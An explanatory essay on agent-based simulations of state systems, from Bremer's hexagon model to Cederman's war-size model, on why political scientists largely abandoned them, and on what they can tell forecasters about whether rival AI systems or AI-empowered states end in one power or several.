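# How much simulations of state systems can tell us about rivalry among AI systems

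## What are simulations of state systems, and what have they found?

State-system simulations are computer models in which simplified states interact by fixed rules. The modeller tracks how many states survive and how large they grow. Political scientists have built these models since the 1970s, largely to examine the old claim that states with no government above them will check whichever one grows too strong, so that several powers survive. People who try to forecast the course of artificial intelligence use the models to ask whether, if several powerful AI systems compete, more than one will last or one will absorb the rest.

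The outcome in which three or more powers of comparable strength coexist is usually called multipolarity. In hegemony, one power dominates or has absorbed all the others. Applied to AI, "multipolarity" has two meanings that are easily confused. The rivals may be AI systems with their own resources, which bargain, threaten and perhaps take one another over. Or they may be states and companies, much as now, some of which AI makes richer or better armed. Simulations of states fit the second meaning better, because the actors in the model and in the forecast are then the same kind of thing, and the forecaster mainly has to ask how AI changes their strengths and costs. To apply any result to rival AIs, the forecaster must first work out what even "territory" and "neighbour" would mean for them.

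### How such a model runs

Most of these simulations are agent-based models, in which the programmer writes rules for individual actors and the overall pattern arises from their interaction. The code does not specify how many powers will remain at the end.

In a simple simulation of a state system, every square of a chessboard-like grid starts as a small state. Each turn begins with every state collecting income from the land it holds. The program then picks a state to act, often at random, and checks whether any of its neighbours is a suitable target. If the rule is to attack when at least twice as strong, a state with 12 units of strength will attack a neighbour with 5 but not one with 9. The program decides the fight by comparing strengths or by a weighted random draw, and deducts the damage from both sides. If the attacker wins, it takes the loser's square and draws income from both squares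 in later turns. The turns repeat, perhaps thousands of times, until the fighting stops or only one state remains.

In these simulations, a state that wins a war gains income, which makes it more likely to win the next one. Unchecked, this feedback would lead one state to conquer all the others. Much of what modellers add to the basic model, including alliances, the cost of war, the difficulty of governing a large territory, and revolt, seems to weaken the feedback, but one of the better-known results in this literature is that some of these additions can strengthen it.

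The two-to-one threshold in the example is a parameter, a number the modeller must set before the program starts. The modeller also makes structural assumptions, which are choices about the form of the model rather than its numbers, such as whether only neighbours may fight or whether a conquered province can break away. A run is one complete pass through the program. Chance enters every run, through the starting resources or the order in which states act, so two runs with identical parameters can end quite differently and modellers can learn very little from just one. At the end of a run, modellers often record the polarity, the number of major powers left. Some also check their runs against a stylized fact, a broad regularity in the historical record, such as the pattern of many small wars and few huge ones.

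The models that follow are nearly all toy models, meaning very simple, heavily idealised and not fitted to any particular real case.

### Models in which states conquer one another

Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka set the pattern for these simulations in 1977 with *Machiavelli in Machina: Or Politics Among Hexagons*. Their simulated states occupied a board of hexagonal cells, assessed their neighbours' strength, looked for allies and took land from the states they defeated. Conquest tended to lead towards a single empire, though not in every simulated world.

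Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll adopted the design for a series of experiments in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990). They varied the costs and spoils of war and the rules by which states decided whom to fight and whom to help, then recorded which states and which systems lasted. Several powers could survive under some of these settings, but the pursuit of power was not enough by itself to produce that result. In a later study they tested a rule of collective security, under which states help the victim of an attack whoever the attacker is. This rule preserved states better than balancing, in which states join forces only to offset a rival's strength.

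These early tallies may be unreliable. According to *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, which presents a newer model in the same line of work, most earlier models relied on only a few runs, which are a poor guide to what usually happens. The newer model also drops the assumption that absorbed provinces stay absorbed, and allows them to secede. In it, chiefdoms, states and empires emerge, persist and collapse over decades to centuries.

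The finding about brakes that work backwards comes from Lars-Erik Cederman's book *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997). Lazer's 2001 review describes its artificial world as a 20-by-20 grid of mini-states, some of them predators and the rest content with the status quo. In each period, every state receives a random quantity of resources for attack and defence. A predator attacks a neighbour when its total resources exceed the neighbour's by a set ratio, and conquers it if its resources at that border are also large enough. Cederman varied the rules for decisions and victory, and could rerun the simulation thousands of times to see how the odds of each outcome changed.

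Two of those changes involved defensive alliances and defence dominance, a condition in which holding ground is easier than taking it. Both made a single hegemon more likely, though realists, who explain world politics by the struggle for power, had thought they were stabilising. Alliances and strong defences slow the growth of every predator, including those that would have grown into counterweights, so when one empire does reach a critical mass, there is no rival of its own size to stop it.

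Lazer admired the result but doubted how widely it applies. The realists Cederman had in mind were writing about a small number of great powers, like those of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while the model begins with hundreds of proto-states. Lazer suggested checking whether the finding held in simulated worlds where a few great powers had already emerged. He also thought that natural and human boundaries might stop an empire before it reached hegemony, as they did when Germany and Italy were formed. Cederman partly addressed this with a variant in which large states extract less per unit of territory than small ones, but he left out the physical and ethnic geography on which empires grow.

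In 2002 Cederman published more models, in which states are compound actors that can form, merge and fall apart on a grid of smaller units. Democracies in these models can recognise one another and act accordingly. The models are best understood as a way to make borders a product of the simulation, and are less conclusive about polarity than the book. A later model in the same family dealt with the sizes of wars.

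*Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011) tests whether states that overrate their own strength do better in war, but it is also the most useful source for a plain count of survivors. Its simulations cover every combination of three grid sizes, boards with and without edges, starting numbers of 10, 50 or 100 states, three levels of how decisive a fight is, and three spreads of confidence, for a total of 162 settings with fifty runs each. A run stopped when one state was left or after fifty steps without fighting, and most runs ended with one state. Overconfident states came to predominate at every setting, as long as wars used up fairly few resources.

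States can also merge without a war. *Trilateral politics in hierarchy war and state formation* presents a more recent model in which states can integrate either for economic gain or through war. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Integration through war was at least 2.5 times as likely as integration for economic gain. Versions of the model with only two actors underestimated cooperative integration and overestimated war, compared with versions that had three.

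### Models in which nobody can be conquered

The political scientist Robert Axelrod removed conquest altogether in the "tribute model" of *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors* (1995). Ten actors stand in a ring, each with two neighbours and an initial wealth between 300 and 500. Each "year", three actors get a chance to demand 250 units from a weaker target, which pays or fights depending on which would lose it less wealth. In a fight, each side loses a quarter of the other's wealth. If the demander has 400 and the target 300, the target fights, because it would lose 100 by fighting and 250 by paying. The demander drops to 325 and the target to 200, so the gap between them widens from 100 to 125 although both are poorer.

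Actors also form commitments to each other, so conflicts can involve more than two neighbours. When one actor pays tribute to another, or two fight on the same side, their commitment to each other rises by ten percentage points. It falls by as much when they fight on opposite sides. In later fights, an actor contributes wealth in proportion to its commitment. An actor can attack a distant target only if every actor in between joins it. These rules produce clusters, typically two, whose members fight together and mostly pay tribute to one strong actor.

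Axelrod ran five populations for 1,000 years each with the same parameters and got five different histories. In one, three actors grew rich, but around the year 911 the strongest was dragged by its commitments to weaker allies into a series of "world wars" that ruined it. Another had four successful actors and no fights after the year 200, and a third had two successful actors. Starting rich did not help, since half of the fourteen actors that ended with more than 10,000 units had begun with less than average. Even in runs as long as 10,000 years, large wars kept recurring and strong actors kept rising and falling.

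The most important variation for a forecaster changed only the geography, and this changed the usual outcome. When Axelrod let every actor reach every other, as navies can, a single powerful actor tended to dominate. The published account covers this result in a few lines and does not include the number of runs, so the result is tentative. Axelrod presumed that a two-dimensional map, where actors have more than two neighbours but cannot reach everybody, would fall somewhere in between.

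A 2018 network version of the tribute model replaces the ring with real countries. It uses formal defence pacts from 1945, 1960, 1980 and 2007, with steel production representing wealth, and lets the countries make demands of one another. The runs vary the share of wealth that a demand takes and how reliably governments act on their calculation of gain. One dominant country tends to emerge, and in many runs the United States and Russia end up as two opposed powers. The leading country failed to expand only where it faced a strong alliance, as in the runs that start from 1980. Unlike Axelrod's worlds, these settle down after some early wars, probably because their alliances are fixed for the whole run, while his kept shifting.

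In *An Abstract Model of Historical Processes* (2016), the legal scholar Michael Poulshock goes further and removes the map. His agents have only power, which they can keep, give away or use to do harm. A gift adds more to the receiver's power than it takes from the giver's, and a unit of harm destroys more than a unit of help creates. In the paper's small worked example, three agents begin with power of 0.3, 1 and 0.6. The second agent gives a tenth of its power to each of the others. The first gives some of its power to the third and attacks the second, while the third keeps all of its power. One step later they have 0.33, 0.71 and 0.79, so the third agent now leads.

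Each agent chooses with an eye to a score,

u = s^α / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where s is the agent's own power, the sum below the line runs over all n agents including itself, and α is a number between 2 and 3. A high α rewards growth, which takes cooperation, and a low one rewards cutting others down. The squares make an agent prefer divided rivals. With power of 1, it scores 1/6 against five rivals that have 1 each, and only 1/26 against a single rival that has 5.

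The 2016 paper describes how to generate a branching tree of futures but reports no results on which agents survive, and Poulshock calls the model "merely hypothetical" for the time being. A follow-up, *The Foundations of Political Realism*, examines which arrangements of power the agents would prefer but leaves open the rule by which they would choose their moves. Poulshock acknowledges choosing its parameter values because "they seemed to give rise to the desired behavior". Neither paper is evidence for multipolarity or for hegemony.

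### Where the results agree and where they part

In the conquest models, power tends to concentrate. Where land changes hands permanently, the number of powers falls, often to one. Even in the more favourable results, several powers survive because of a specific condition, such as a collective security rule or a strong opposing alliance, and self-interest alone is not enough. Axelrod's variation with unlimited reach supports the same conclusion.

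The models' findings on alliances seem to conflict. Collective security helped more states survive in Cusack and Stoll's model, and alliances held back the strongest country in the network version of the tribute model, but defensive alliances helped a hegemon emerge in Cederman's model. Different starting points may explain part of this. Cederman's model starts with hundreds of tiny states, so alliances that slow growth also hold back states that could later have counterbalanced the hegemon. The network version starts with great powers already in place, so alliances mainly hold back the leader. This explanation is a conjecture, and Lazer's proposed check, on simulated worlds that already contain a few great powers, would be a fair test of it.

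The models also differ on whether the system ever settles. Most cases in *Fortune Favours the Bold* ended with one state, but Axelrod's populations never settled, and secession keeps breaking up empires in the model of early societies. If the system keeps changing, the number of powers depends on when one stops the simulation. Forecasters usually care about a particular date, but Axelrod's "year" is only a name for a cycle and doesn't correspond to a calendar year.

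Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of dominance, which is wealth and obedience in the tribute models and land in the conquest models. All ten of Axelrod's actors survive every run because the rules forbid conquest, so in a literal sense several powers always persist, but an actor that hands over its surplus whenever a stronger one demands it is hardly a pole. Anyone combining results from different models has to decide which kind of dominance matters for the question about AI.

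### Possible, usual, probable

People use results like these to support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the stated rules can produce a given outcome, which a single run is enough to show. Axelrod made only this claim for the tribute model. He called it an "existence proof" that simple local rules can generate larger political units, and added that nobody would expect its answers to be necessarily accurate for the real world.

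A claim about what usually happens needs more evidence, because the outcome has to appear in most runs and still do so when the modeller changes the settings. Five runs of the tribute model cannot show this. *Fortune Favours the Bold* tried 162 settings, which is enough to say that one state usually remains in its model, within the range tested.

Saying that an outcome has a given probability in the real world is a much bigger step, even when the simulation produces a percentage. Suppose that hegemony follows in 90 per cent of runs where attack is easy and in 20 per cent where it is hard. A modeller who runs both versions equally often will report 55 per cent. But if there is only a one in ten chance that attack is easy in the real world, the same model implies 27 per cent, and more runs can't establish whether one in ten is right. The 2.5-to-1 ratio in *Trilateral politics in hierarchy war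 and state formation* is likewise a ratio of frequencies in an artificial world. A forecaster would need some reason to think that the inputs vary in the real world as they do in the program before treating it as the odds on real mergers.

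## Why did political scientists largely stop building them?

Few political scientists now simulate whole state systems, but the history only partly supports the conclusion that the discipline tried these models and found them false. Several projects cost too much, had too few users or lost their builders to other work, although critics also raised objections that bear on whether the results are true.

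### From players to programs

The work began with human players. In 1957 the American social scientist Harold Guetzkow started research, with US military support, that led to the Inter-Nation Simulation. *Endogenizing Politics* (2024), an archival history, describes a game with five imaginary nations and two players for each, one in charge of domestic policy and the other of foreign policy. The players followed events in a shared "World Newspaper", negotiated in writing, and had to keep their populations satisfied enough to stay in office. Other researchers used versions of the game to study the spread of nuclear weapons and to try to recreate the outbreak of the First World War.

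The players were inventive but expensive. Looking back, Guetzkow (1987), in *Development and Utilization of Global/World Models in International Affairs*, wrote that social scientists valued the creativity of policy-makers in such exercises, but that the cost of using experienced adults often forced them to run everything on a computer. (Some researchers now give the players' roles to language models.)

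Stuart Bremer, who later built the hexagon model with Mihalka, had come across the game as a student. In *National and International Systems*, Bremer (1970) replaced the players with decision rules and called the result SIPER, for Simulated International Processer. He ran 24 worlds of five nations each and checked whether nations' attributes were related to their behaviour in the same way as among real nations. About two-thirds of the relationships matched, compared with just under half in the Inter-Nation Simulation.

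SIPER also had faults that Bremer could identify. Its nations traded too little, their economies barely grew, and all 24 worlds had an arms race, in which the share of income spent on defence rose by 7 to 31 per cent per period. Bremer traced the arms races to the program's rules, which let a major power hold its defence spending steady or raise it but made little provision for a cut. Since rivals wanted only to match each other, spending should have levelled off once they were equal. But military strength wore out at random rates, so one side kept falling behind and the race resumed.

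Bremer thought these faults could be fixed. The model had no map, no military conflict and no way for alliances to change, so it could not show whether one power would absorb the others. He wanted to add all three, and the 1977 hexagon model had a map and wars of conquest.

### The global models

Other modellers had meanwhile tried to simulate the whole world economy. The best-known result was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report based on WORLD3, a model of population, resources and pollution. Critics complained that it left out politics. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist at the Berlin Science Center, set out to build a model that included it. Bremer led the work there on this model, called GLOBUS, from 1979. According to *Endogenizing Politics*, it took about 40 people some eight years. The model had 25 nations, plus an artificial one for the rest of the world, and solved 8,000 equations,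 compared with 150 in WORLD3.

GLOBUS was not a conquest model. Its nations taxed, traded, armed and sent one another "hostility" and "cooperation", which the team measured with a database of about half a million events from press reports. For American hostility towards the Soviet Union, the rule was

change in US hostility = 4.2 × (187.6 + 0.21 × Soviet hostility − current US hostility).

The first two terms in the brackets give the level towards which US hostility moves, and 4.2 sets the speed. If Soviet hostility is 400 points, US hostility moves towards 271.6, and it still moves towards 187.6 if Soviet hostility falls to zero. A substantial part of the Cold War hostility in the equation was therefore a constant, which would remain until someone changed it.

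The set of nations in GLOBUS was also fixed. When someone suggested in 1984 that the team simulate German reunification, they declined, partly because the subject was politically explosive and partly because the model could not represent structural change. Its runs extended to 2010, but three of its 25 nations (East Germany, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia) no longer existed by the start of 1993.

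Development of the model had already ended in 1988, before any of the three disappeared, though their disappearance would have been a good reason to abandon it. The project's more immediate problem was a lack of users. An evaluation committee wrote in 1985 that GLOBUS "must go to the customer, so to speak". The team held workshops for politicians and produced a version for personal computers, which had around 100 registered users in August 1992, mostly students and lecturers. A German member of parliament cited the model's results in a 1985 debate on development policy, which politicians rarely did.

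Enthusiasm for global models had already cooled by the end of the 1970s. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis was the main meeting place for global modellers. Its director told one of their symposia he was "gratified" that nobody had proposed the institute build another global model. Guetzkow himself said such models made "overwhelming" demands on scholarly resources.

Bremer went on to direct the Correlates of War project, which collects data on past wars. His colleague Barry Hughes kept modelling, and his International Futures model is still in use.

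### Realpolitik and after

Cusack and Stoll's realpolitik simulations came out of the same Berlin centre. Their program, EARTH (Evaluating Alternative Realpolitik Theses), dealt far more with the survival of states than GLOBUS did. But the next major project of this kind came from a newcomer, Cederman, whose 1997 book and later models made him the leading figure in the field.

After a 2003 model of the sizes of wars, Cederman put much of his effort into data on civil war. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), which he wrote with Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min, used a new dataset of ethnic groups' access to state power around the world since 1946 and found that groups shut out of power were more likely to rebel. The subject was close to that of his simulations, which had dealt with how states form and break up, but now he could compare hundreds of real groups.

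Cederman also co-wrote *Fortune Favours the Bold*, the study of overconfident states, which came out a year later in a general science journal. His career suggests that he found data more productive for some questions, and gives no sign that he thought his earlier results were mistaken.

### How large was the decline?

The field was never large. The organisation theorist James March wrote in 2001 that computer simulation had "settled into a tiny niche" in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly on the edge of social science. *Theory building via agent-based modeling in public administration research*, which quotes him, also notes that agent-based models gained attention in public administration in the 2010s. Guetzkow counted almost thirty wide-scope models in 1987, but that count included purely economic ones.

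The best evidence of decline would be a count of the simulation articles published each year. *The International Relations Discipline* (2007) presents a database of every article in twelve leading journals from 1980 to 2006, which could be used to make this count, but nobody seems to have published one. Even such a count would measure what journals accept better than what scholars do. According to *International Relations in the US Academy*, most scholars say they use qualitative methods, yet the top journals publish more quantitative work.

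In 1999 Paul Johnson argued in *Simulation Modeling in Political Science* that simulation was naturally suited to problems with many interacting actors and could go further than statistics or formal mathematics. In *From Agents to Outcomes*, Pepinsky (2005) called the simulation of international politics a "vibrant" field but judged its contributions to the study of international relations "rather marginal". Both reviewers may have been right, since a small group of researchers can be active without much influence on their colleagues.

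More recent surveys of computer methods give simulation less room. Ünver (2019), in *Computational International Relations*, defines the subject in terms of mining large quantities of digital data and treats modelling as one of five approaches. Ergurum (2025), in *The Transition from Quantitative to Computational Methods in Foreign Policy Analysis*, names three methods as among the most used: text analysis, geospatial analysis and network analysis. Students who learn computational methods today will probably learn to analyse large collections of documents and may never write rules for a simulated state.

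*Agent-Based Models*, a 2014 article by Scott de Marchi and Scott Page in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, presents the main contrary view, describing the use of such models in political science as growing. This is compatible with a decline in state-system simulation, because much of the newer work dealt with other subjects. Michael Laver and Ernest Sergenti, for example, simulated parties competing for votes, and Nils Weidmann and Idean Salehyan simulated ethnic violence and segregation in Baghdad. Researchers can check these models against many elections or neighbourhoods, but they have only one international system to compare a simulation with, and its great powers change slowly.

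Simulations of relations between states also continued. *Agents, Networks And Empirical Data* models international alliances, and *Agents in Conflict* compares models of international crises. Both are doctoral dissertations from George Mason University, which teaches computational social science as a separate discipline. Together with the recent models from the previous section, they suggest that some of the work moved out of political science departments. It is therefore reasonable to say that political scientists "largely stopped" simulating whole state systems, but wrong to say that they largely stopped agent-based modelling in general. The claim about state systems is based on reviews and researchers' careers, and a proper count could still change it.

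### Who are the actors, and what are the rules?

The most developed intellectual objection comes from Pepinsky, who asks the reader to imagine an engineer trying to understand lift, the force that keeps an aircraft in the air. She programs a simulated wind tunnel containing air particles and a winged body, with rules for how the particles move and push. The body stays put at low speeds but rises when she raises the speed enough, although she never programmed it to rise.

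The engineer relied on a great deal of physics, even though she seemed to start from ignorance. She knew how air acts on a surface and that she could leave out birds and chairs. Pepinsky thinks that someone who simulates world politics has no comparable knowledge. Realists treat states as the actors that matter. Other scholars think that companies, ethnic groups, government departments or individual leaders affect the outcome in ways that a model made only of states leaves out.

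The models' rules are just as open to dispute. Many scholars hold that democracies rarely fight one another, and if they are right, a model needs to include each state's type of government. Most models let a state attack only its neighbours. Pepinsky points out that Cederman kept this rule in his 2003 model even though he acknowledged research showing that wars with an ally's enemy are more common than wars between neighbours. The models usually place states on a flat grid with edges, unlike the Earth's surface, and Pepinsky found almost no work on whether the grid's shape affected the results.

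*Global Models*, a 1985 review of simulation research, had made part of this complaint twenty years earlier when it objected that many models reduced international relations to relations between nations.

The objection to treating states as the actors also applies to written and mathematical theories, which have to choose their actors too. Pepinsky grants that several schools opposed to realism also build on states. But a programmer has to specify details that an essayist can leave vague, such as the range of an attack, and the effects of small differences in those details can grow over thousands of turns.

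Disagreement about which actors and rules to include matters only if the choice changes the outcome, and modellers can test that. The few tests so far have given mixed results. Unlimited reach changed the usual outcome in Axelrod's tribute model, which is the kind of dependence that worried Pepinsky. But the main result of *Fortune Favours the Bold*, published after his critique, held on boards with and without edges. The critique therefore gives a forecaster good reason to distrust a result that rests on one choice of actors and rules, but much less reason to distrust one that has held under several. Pepinsky drew a similar lesson. He urged modellers to try assumptions from rival theories and explicitly did not want them to give up simulation.

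### Competition from other methods

Game theory offered another way to study conflict with a few explicit assumptions, and its proofs cover every parameter value those assumptions allow, whereas simulation runs cover only the values someone tried. Game theorists also studied bargaining, which most conquest models leave out. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon pointed out that war destroys resources, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. A theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach it. Fearon's answers included private information about strength and the inability to make promises that the other side can trust. In a typical conquest model, a state attacks because it is strong enough, and the weaker state cannot offer a deal, although targets in Axelrod's model can pay tribute.

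The conquest models leave out bargaining, which affects what they can show about polarity. If weak states can usually avoid conquest by making concessions, fewer of them will disappear, though they may end up as dependants. But if a growing power cannot credibly promise to stop after one concession, its neighbours may fight early. Bargaining could change the result in either direction, so this gap does not show that the models' usual outcome is wrong.

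Game theory had limits too, since it becomes hard to use when dozens of dissimilar actors interact repeatedly. Simulation is most useful in those cases. The economist Ken Binmore argued that game theory and simulation were essentially the same enterprise.

Simulation lost students and journal space to statistics. Ünver describes *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), by Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba, as the key text in almost all methods classes and the source of the discipline's orthodoxy. The book taught students to draw causal conclusions from observations. Pepinsky stressed that simulation output is not an observation, because it already reflects the theory the modeller wants to test.

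The supply of real data also grew. Government agencies, hoping to give warning of crises, paid for much of the early work on event data, and computers later replaced the people who coded news reports. A doctoral student with a few years to finish a thesis could now test an idea about conflict against thousands of recorded events. Building a simulation took longer, and the student still had to persuade examiners that its states resembled real ones.

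Modellers made matters worse by seldom checking one another's work. Axelrod complained in 1997 that researchers constantly produced new simulations but hardly ever replicated anyone else's. Exceptions included Bremer, who printed his whole program at the back of his thesis, and the GLOBUS team, which began by trying to reproduce the results of WORLD3 and two of its successors. But one reviewer called the book on GLOBUS a "difficult-to-read thousand-page tome", and few outsiders could have rebuilt the model from it. Without shared code, each new modeller tended to start from scratch, and results did not accumulate as they did in statistical work on a common dataset.

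### What the decline is evidence of

The decline of these simulations is weak evidence that the conquest models were wrong. It would have looked much the same if they were right and power does tend to concentrate when land changes hands for good. Guetzkow's players would still have been expensive, GLOBUS would still have lacked customers, and students would still have learned statistics because their courses required it.

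Some of the objections do bear on whether the models' results are true, but they are just as strong however many people left the field. The fixed list of nations in GLOBUS would have been as serious a defect if the model had been widely used. The same is true of the missing bargains in the conquest models and the dispute over who the actors are. A forecaster should weigh these objections for each model and should not count the field's decline as further evidence against the results.

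Defenders of simulation can fairly reply that political scientists dropped the models without refuting them. No critic discussed here found an error in Cederman's program or showed from the historical record that defensive alliances never help a hegemon. Pepinsky argued that modellers had not justified their assumptions, but did not show that the assumptions were false.

The reply is weaker than it may sound, though, because a toy model with no real countries or dates yields few predictions that can be checked against the historical record. Bremer tested SIPER on dozens of relationships, and it failed on about a third of them. Few of the later conquest models underwent a comparable test, so their survival is weak evidence in their favour.

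The lack of replication should affect a forecaster more than anything else in this history, because a result that only one team has produced may come from a programming error or from an incidental choice that nobody examined. Cederman's finding about alliances is one such result. Lazer's proposed check would need little computing time today, and a busier field would probably have run it long ago. The lack of replication gives no reason to expect hegemony rather than multipolarity, or the reverse.

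## What does it show when a simulation reproduces a pattern from history?

*Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman, 2001) presents the best-known conquest model that has been compared with historical data. Its simulated wars follow the same statistical pattern as real ones. However, other processes also produce this pattern, and it has little to do with how many powers survive.

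### Richardson's law

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist, listed the deadly conflicts of 1820 to 1945, both civil and international, and grouped them by death toll to the nearest power of ten. He counted 188 that killed about 1,000 people, 63 that killed about 10,000, 24 that killed about 100,000 and 5 that killed about a million. The two world wars made up the ten-million class. The number of conflicts fell to roughly a third with each tenfold increase in deaths. Political scientists had few regularities as strong as this one, and Cederman complained that hardly anyone had tried to explain it.

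When every tenfold increase in size cuts the frequency by the same factor, the sizes follow a power law. If P(S > s) is the share of wars with more than s deaths, then

P(S > s) = C × s^D,

where C is a positive constant and D a negative one. In logarithms this becomes log P = log C + D × log s, a straight line with slope D. Cederman (2003), in *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles*, the later version of the study, fitted the line to 97 interstate wars between 1820 and 1997 and got

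log P(S > s) = 1.27 − 0.41 × log s.

On this line, about 43 per cent of wars kill more than 10,000 people and 6 or 7 per cent kill more than a million. With this slope, the share falls by a factor of 10^0.41, or about 2.6, for each tenfold increase in deaths. A war therefore has about a 39 per cent chance of growing at least ten times larger, whether it has already killed ten thousand people or a million.

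A straight line on such a plot is weak evidence of a power law, because the share of wars above a given size can only fall as the size rises, and many falling curves look nearly straight. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, applied a stricter test to 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. A power law was plausible only for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Below that size the curve bends. The slope for the larger wars was −0.53, steeper than −0.41. Richardson's law therefore describes large wars fairly well, although 51 cases are too few to rule out every similar curve, and the slope depends on the smallest war included.

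### From 900 states to six

The 2001 model starts with 900 states, each occupying one square of a 30-by-30 grid. One state in twenty begins with some resources and the rest with none, so a few have a head start in conquering others. States collect all the income from land near their capital but only about 20 per cent from land far away. They send most of their forces to borders where the neighbour is strong or already fighting.

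A state attacks when its forces at one border outnumber the neighbour's by about 2.2 to 1. Chance matters only near this threshold. By the model's formula, a state with twice its neighbour's local strength attacks less than 1 per cent of the time, and one with 2.4 times the strength attacks about 99 per cent of the time. A victory normally wins a single province. If that province is the enemy's capital, the enemy state collapses and its other provinces become independent.

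In the run that Cederman describes most fully, conquest had reduced the 900 states to 66 by step 500. Most borders were quiet by then, because neither side had enough of an advantage to attack. He then introduced a military innovation that favours the attacker. Each state has a one in a thousand chance per step of adopting it, and adoption lowers the advantage the state needs to attack by 10 per cent, to about 2 to 1. A state that leads its neighbour by 2.1 to 1 therefore has enough of an advantage to attack only after adopting the innovation.

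One attack can then lead to others, because the loser has less left to defend its remaining borders and a state fighting on one front has fewer forces for the others. In the sample run, the first wave of conquest came between steps 770 and 809 and stayed local. By step 10,000, after a series of much larger wars, six states remained, and all six had the innovation.

Cederman compares this process to a sandpile, with the spread of the innovation as the falling sand and the wars as the avalanches. Grains fall at a steady rate and usually cause small slides or none, but occasionally one sets off an avalanche. Physicists use the term self-organised criticality for systems that reach this condition without anyone adjusting them. The sample run produced about twenty wars, and the two largest accounted for 70 per cent of the fighting.

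### How close is the match?

The wars of the sample run fell roughly on a line with a slope of −0.36, close to the historical −0.41. Since this was one run with about twenty wars, Cederman went back to the 66-state map and ran the second phase 30 times for each of three sizes of innovation. When the innovation lowered the attack threshold by 5 per cent, the slope was −0.75. With 15 per cent it was −0.41, the same as the historical figure, and with 10 per cent it fell in between.

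The lines stayed fairly straight in all three batches, except for a sharp drop among the very largest wars, whose size the small grid limits. But the slope depended on the size of the innovation, and nobody has measured by what percentage real innovations lower the advantage an attacker wants. An exact match at 15 per cent is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

The two slopes also describe different quantities. The historical slope is for battle deaths. The 2001 model had no deaths, so Cederman measured a war's size by counting the pairs of states fighting at each step and adding up the counts. The slopes are comparable if deaths grow in proportion to this measure. If deaths grow with its square, the model's slope of −0.41 corresponds to about −0.2 in deaths, which no longer matches the historical slope.

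The 2003 version removed this problem by adding up the damage each side suffers, but it is a rather different model in other ways too. About 200 states share a 50-by-50 grid, the attack threshold is 3 to 1, and new technology lets a capital collect taxes and fight further from home instead of making states bolder. A war also puts neighbouring states on alert, so they look for a chance to attack at every step instead of about once in a hundred steps. The sample run ended with 35 states.

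*From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles* reports fifteen runs of this version, with slopes between −0.64 and −0.49 and a median of −0.55. All fifteen are steeper than −0.41, but the median is close to the −0.53 that Clauset later found for large wars. Better statistics therefore improved the second model's match with the historical data, but the first model no longer matches well.

The historical slope also varies with the period. *Toward a non-equilibrium approach to political violence* (Cederman 2008), a set of conference slides, divides the wars of the great powers at the French Revolution and reports a slope of −0.69 before 1789 and −0.39 after it. The table compares the main figures.

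| Wars | Slope | Factor by which the share falls when size rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1820–1997 | −0.41 | 2.6 |
| Interstate wars with at least 7,061 deaths, 1823–2003 | −0.53 | 3.4 |
| Great-power wars before 1789 | −0.69 | 4.9 |
| Great-power wars after 1789 | −0.39 | 2.5 |
| 2001 model, innovation of 5 per cent | −0.75 | 5.6 |
| 2001 model, innovation of 15 per cent | −0.41 | 2.6 |
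| 2003 model, median of the standard runs | −0.55 | 3.5 |
| 2003 model without new technology | −1.32 | 21 |
| 2003 model without alerts | −1.34 | 22 |

Historical slopes range from −0.39 to −0.69, so a wide range of model results would count as a match. But the last two rows show that a model can still fail to match. When either new technology or alerts were removed, very large wars almost disappeared. The largest war in a typical run was then only about 25 to 40 times the size of the smallest, compared with more than 10,000 times in the standard runs. This is the study's most informative result because it identifies two things the model needs to produce very large wars. It doesn't show whether real wars grow large for the same reasons.

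### Other routes to the same line

Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, a problem methodologists call equifinality. In an endnote, Pepinsky illustrates it with a deliberately crude alternative to Cederman's model. In this alternative, leaders alone decide on war and peace. Most are willing to fight a small war, but they become less willing to continue as it grows, and their limits follow a logistic (S-shaped) distribution.

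Pepinsky gives no algebra, but one way to fill it in is to write the share of wars that grow beyond size s as

P(S > s) = 1 / (1 + (s/m)^k),

where m is the size by which half of all wars have ended. When s is much larger than m, this is almost exactly (m/s)^k, which is a power law with slope −k. Setting k to 0.41 gives the historical slope without a map, conquest or technology. Pepinsky did not believe this story and called its assumptions "wildly inaccurate". He asked whether the same might be true of a simulation that matches the data equally well.

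Other researchers have proposed competing explanations that they do believe. In *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019) started from the attacks and battles within a war. The death tolls of these events also follow a rough power law, but with a much steeper slope of around −1.5. They simulated 1,000 wars, with no states or territory, by drawing a random number of events for each war and adding up the deaths. Samples of 100 of these wars typically had slopes between −0.5 and −0.7, in line with real wars. The slopes were shallower than for single events because a few simulated wars had both many events and unusually deadly ones.

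However, it explains one power law with another, since the events are themselves drawn from a power law. To explain the events, Spagat and colleagues rely on an earlier theory in which armed groups keep merging and breaking up. *Robustness of steady state and stochastic cyclicity in generalized coalescence-fragmentation models* (2023) examines models of this kind and finds that a broad class of them is consistent with Richardson's law. In *Casualty Dynamics in Wars and Terrorism and the Scale-Free Organization of Social Systems*, Piepers rejects both Cederman's explanation and the one based on merging groups, and derives the pattern from the way societies are physically organised.

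Cederman's own work adds to the list. His 2001 model produced the line with an innovation that makes states bolder, and his 2003 model did so with one that extends their reach. The 2001 draft also mentions a separate model in which nationalist mobilisation produced it.

A match with history supports a mechanism only to the extent that rival mechanisms would have failed to produce the same pattern, and here several of them do produce it. Cederman's model still has one advantage over Pepinsky's leaders and Spagat's events, because nobody put a power law, or a curve that turns into one, into its rules. Cederman wrote that the result strengthened his confidence in self-organised criticality but that "stronger confidence does not equal conclusive corroboration".

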